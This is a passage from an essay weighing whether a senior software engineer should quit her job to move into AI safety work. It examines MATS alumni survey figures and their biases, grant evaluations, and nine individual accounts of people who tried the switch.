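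The people MATS interviewed thought agents might make it harder for beginners to get hired. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad design choices, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years, and they expected research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and projects, to become more valuable. BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, and they similarly wanted people who could lead their own work and be useful immediately.

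*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, offers a more hopeful view, covering how coding agents are beginning to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both views could be right, because Alice can now run her first experiment much sooner, but so can everyone else, and employers have less reason to pay her just for running it.

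Coding agents weaken the case for leaving work to spend months learning to write machine learning code by hand. Alice still needs to understand a model well enough to notice when an agent's results are wrong, and building a small transformer herself is probably a good way to learn that. But employers can now infer less from whether someone meets DeepMind's old rule of thumb about reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours, because an agent can do much of the work.

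AI may also be making it easier to study alone. The Finnish organisers found that language models helped their participants significantly when the teacher wasn't around. Participants in ARENA's sixth course estimated that learning the interpretability material on their own would take 3.5 weeks. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh course and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI tools could explain the fall, but so could the larger number of PhDs in the eighth course.

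As a senior engineer, Alice can already recognise badly designed software, and she can practise with coding agents at her current job. She is less likely to learn research taste there. The people MATS interviewed considered it perhaps the hardest skill to teach, and they valued fellowships partly because fellows get time to develop it while someone experienced is watching.

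## What happened to people who made the move

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. It gave these figures when advertising its summer 2026 programme, by which time 446 fellows had taken part. It didn't explain how it calculated the percentages, but it has published the details behind an earlier, very similar figure.

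In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (limiting the harm AI systems could do if alignment fails). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 56 people (78%).

The survey has no data on what the other 85 were doing. The share working in the field would be 36% (56 out of 157) if none of them were, 90% if all of them were, and 57% if they were half as likely to be as the people who answered. People who have given up on a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%, although some of the 85 may have been busy in safety jobs. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, which would avoid this problem. The newer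 80% may come from that research, but MATS doesn't say so.

The 78% also includes people without jobs, because it counts those "conducting alignment research independently", which could describe someone with a year's grant or someone living on their savings. Without the independent researchers, 35 people remain (at least 22% of all alumni), and some of them are interns. One alumnus had been applying for suitable safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another, a former machine learning engineer, thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

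MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The analysis has no named author and is hosted outside MATS's main website, but MATS almost certainly produced it, because it uses MATS's application records and offers advice for the next MATS cohort. Its figures are inconsistent. In the summary, 50–80% or more of each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but in the table below it the range is 83–100%, or about 95% of the 106 people covered overall. The table also lists about 81% of them at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some people on those companies' safety teams could reasonably count in both categories, but such a large overlap looks more like a mistake in sorting the answers.

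Nearly a third of those 106 people were also from the eighth cohort, which ran that same summer, so they had had little time to leave the field. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Clay, covers a broader group of 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, but described this as a rough indication. Asked by a reader who counted, Clay admitted to having no formal definition and to "eyeballing it a bit". The data cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have returned to other work may leave it out. Some of the 647 were still on a fellowship. MATS had reported a similar figure, which Clay found reassuring, but the two figures aren't independent because a third of the people in the dataset were MATS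 fellows.

Clay's count of repeat fellowships needed less judgement. Seventy-two people, or 11%, did another fellowship after their first. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, also a research fellowship. Someone who leaves a job for a three-month fellowship may therefore need a second one, and may have a gap without pay in between.

### Resigning without a place

If 80% of MATS fellows end up in AI safety, that rate still wouldn't apply to someone who quit a job without a fellowship. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's previous programme had accepted about 4% or 5% of applicants, so an average applicant would have roughly a 4% chance of reaching the field through MATS. Some rejected applicants find another way in, but nobody seems to have published how many. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers. No alumni survey covers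 the later careers of the more than 2,000 applicants who didn't receive an offer.

MATS also picks people who already look likely to do well. About 15% of its fellows have PhDs, and Kidd said fellows with research experience do much better on average. Some fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, so even the 80% figure doesn't measure what the programme adds. Kidd also said many people do a moderate amount of retraining and then can't get hired.

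To estimate Alice's chances, someone would have to spend two or three years following everyone who resigned in a particular year, including those who never got onto a programme. The LTFF could have done something close to this, because it paid many people to study on their own.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) seems to be the only outside evaluation of the fund's grants. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants worth $803,650 in total. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had fallen short, and Sempere couldn't find enough information about the other six. Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%, although the eleven that went well make up 48% of the grants and 40% of the money. Only one of the 23 grants was for upskilling, so the evaluation can't show whether paying people to study works.

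Still, Sempere noticed that people did much better when they had already done the kind of work they were applying for. That fits a pattern in which people do the work unpaid, show they can do it, and then get paid for it. It is also a reason to start the work before resigning.

The fund's managers later said they were evaluating upskilling grants and expected to publish the results eventually. Informally, they thought the grants often helped people move into useful work sooner. They do not seem to have published the evaluation, and EA Funds reported no results for grant recipients when it announced the fund's closure.

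### Nine attempts

Without that evaluation, the best evidence about resigning comes from individual accounts. Of the people in this table, only Cameron Holmes kept his job until he had a new one.

| Person | Starting point | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey, 2022–23 | Software engineer for 3.5 years, with an LTFF grant | Well over a year | Job at the UK government's AI task force |
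| Engineer who moved into AI policy, 2023 | Software engineer with friends in the field | 3 months | Nine-month job organising an event |
| Alexandra Souly | Microsoft engineer, with a grant | A master's degree and an internship | Job at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Startup co-founder, with a grant for 3–6 months | An internship | Job at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation |
| Developer who quit in 2017 | Software job | A year | No offer, returned to web development |
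| Richard Möhn, 2016–20 | Computer science degree, later nine months of funding | Four years | Money ran out, returned to software |
| Engineer with a six-month plan, 2022 | Several years as a senior developer | More than two years | Short programmes and a paid bounty |
| Developer in Canada, 2023–26 | Five years in software, then a policy degree | About three years | No interviews |
| Cameron Holmes, until 2025 | Product manager in finance, still employed | 18 months | Job as a research manager at MATS |

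The table has about as many successes as failures, but that isn't evidence that Alice would have an even chance. A funder picked two of the successes as examples, and many people who fail never write about it. Successes can also go unreported. Someone who finds a job in three weeks may never write about it, whereas someone who has a year of disappointment has plenty to write about, and forum readers thank them for being honest. Sempere at first took a lack of information online as a sign that a grant had failed, then learned that some of these grants had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

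### The people who got in

Bailey was a senior software engineer who had done half of an online machine learning course in the evenings, a background close to Alice's. The LTFF paid Bailey three-quarters of a contractor's salary for six months of study, plus money for tutoring and computing. Bailey planned to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, but was still pleased with the results. At 20 hours a week, the 290 hours that Alice might need to learn ARENA's material alone would take more than 14 weeks, even without a job.

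Five months into the grant, Bailey won a place at MATS but didn't get much done there. The projects weren't ready at the start, and Bailey spent too much time trying to improve at mathematics instead of using existing strengths in engineering. Bailey then switched to interpretability, applied to MATS again, and gave up partway through the two-week trial project. By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding for more interpretability work.

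That project improved once Bailey began doing engineering tasks for a stronger researcher. Bailey then applied for jobs testing AI models, reached a late stage of one company's hiring process, and was working for the UK task force by 2024. Bailey had also decided to stop if the job search failed and funders refused twice.

The engineer who moved into AI policy found work faster, in three months, but also had some luck. They ignored the job advertisement in a group chat because it was for an intern with experience of planning events. The director of an AI safety centre where they had volunteered then contacted them personally to suggest applying. The work was mostly operations, and the engineer called it the hardest job they had ever done. By early 2025 they had finished a second events job but had not found a permanent career, and were looking for something new.

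Coefficient Giving presents Souly and Cai as examples of what its grants can do. Souly's grant paid for a summer of study and a master's degree in machine learning, so her route took much longer than the six months Alice has in mind. She then interned at a university research centre before joining the institute.

Cai planned to spend his grant on introductory safety projects, but dropped the plan when SecureBio offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. So even in a success story chosen by the funder, the grant sped up the move but may not have caused it.

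Two of Coefficient Giving's other examples show how gradual the change can be. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, was the student who did four months of part-time study and internships. He then worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and is now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance through a funded year at two research organisations and then a funded PhD.

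Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also started gradually. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he began safety research alongside his PhD with an LTFF grant in 2022, and later paused the PhD, went to MATS, and founded Apollo. Hobbhahn says the grant mattered because he stopped worrying about whether the move was financially responsible, and because someone else thought he was good enough to bet on. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote the piece and admits to cherry-picking its stories.

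### The people who didn't

The developer who quit in 2017 planned their study roughly around a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had described on a podcast, and checked the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. A year later, the developer had no offers from the safety organisations they had tried and was too burned out to interview even for an ordinary machine learning job. The developer advised anyone about to do the same to apply for funding quickly, avoid spending too much of their savings, find other people to study with, and set a firm date for going back to work, preferably within four to six months.

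Möhn's attempt lasted longer. He lived in southern Japan, far from other researchers, and had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, at about $5,000 a month. The LTFF and another fund then turned him down. He thought he had tried to produce research too soon and moved between too many topics, and that he should have spent the first couple of years learning machine learning. He later agreed with a commenter that an ordinary machine learning job would have been a good way to do that. Each job application also took him up to a week, so Alice may not be able to fit every application into an evening.

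These two cases are old, and someone in the same position today would have more places to apply. MATS didn't exist until the winter of 2021–22, and the UK task force that hired Bailey was created after that. Both people were able to fall back on software work, as Alice plans to. But they did so before coding agents existed, so their experience is weak evidence that she could do the same in 2026.

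The engineer who planned to retrain in six months had support from Open Philanthropy and a stipend from a machine learning safety course. But Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and the engineer moved to another country in the summer. They also read English too slowly to keep up with research and spent too long on theory when they were better suited to engineering.

One person who made the move put 453 hours into a single project in 2023, which produced a workshop paper but took up most of the year. Afterwards they thought several small studies would have been better. They took part in both ARENA and MATS, but got more out of a UK government bounty scheme, which paid them for about three weeks of work. They don't mention a permanent job. Someone like this could truthfully say in a survey that they were doing independent safety research, and would then count towards a figure like MATS's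 78%.

The developer in Canada had the most discouraging result. They had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and five years in software, and won scholarships for a master's in international affairs. They sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks and finished with a government internship. They then applied for every government technology policy job they could find, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews.

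Throughout, officials and researchers had told the developer that they sounded extremely well qualified. Such praise is easy to give, and an interview is much better evidence. The developer had also assumed that because government clearly needed people who understood AI, it would be hiring them. If they had looked for vacancies and applied for a few before starting the degree, as Beard advises, they might have discovered the problem two years earlier. Even so, they don't expect to regret the attempt, partly because they had enjoyed being good at something again after years of feeling merely adequate as a programmer.

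Whether someone in the field had already seen the person work seems to have mattered more than funding. Möhn and the engineer with the six-month plan both had some funding, so that alone doesn't explain who succeeded. Cai's employer had first taken him on as an intern, and the policy engineer got the crucial message from someone they had volunteered for. Employers also told MATS that they want references from people they trust. But this isn't a requirement, since Bailey seems to have got the task force job through an ordinary application.

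### Evenings, with two children

Holmes had worked in finance for more than ten years and led a team of product managers. He had two young daughters, and his wife supported the change even though she wasn't especially interested in effective altruism. He took BlueDot's alignment course in the evenings, finished a technical project for it, went to meetups and conferences, and got advice from 80,000 Hours. He applied for ten positions without getting an interview.

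If Alice resigned and sent two applications a month, ten rejections would use up five of her six months. Holmes still had his salary, so he could keep looking, and after 18 months he found a job at MATS. He took a large pay cut, but he and his wife had agreed in advance on the minimum they needed. He had also ruled out short-term and grant-funded work, which excluded many of the usual ways into the field.

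His job is to support and advise researchers, which is similar to helping run an internship programme, as he did shortly before leaving finance. His experience suggests that an employed person can move into a role that uses skills they already have. It is weaker evidence that someone can retrain as a technical researcher in the evenings, particularly if, like the startup engineer, they are exhausted after work.

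Looking for work while employed can also take a long time. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, Chapman says he started looking for work on existential risks in 2023, at 57, after 30 years in leadership roles. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and meetings with some 140 people, and had applied for 21 jobs. A commenter on *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* thought he would do more good by staying in his career and donating than by searching year after year. Chapman agreed this might be true, but he was somewhat burned out in his job and wanted to work on the problem himself.

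At 30 hours a week, 740 hours is almost six months. If Alice resigned and her search took as many hours as Chapman's, she would use up nearly all her savings.
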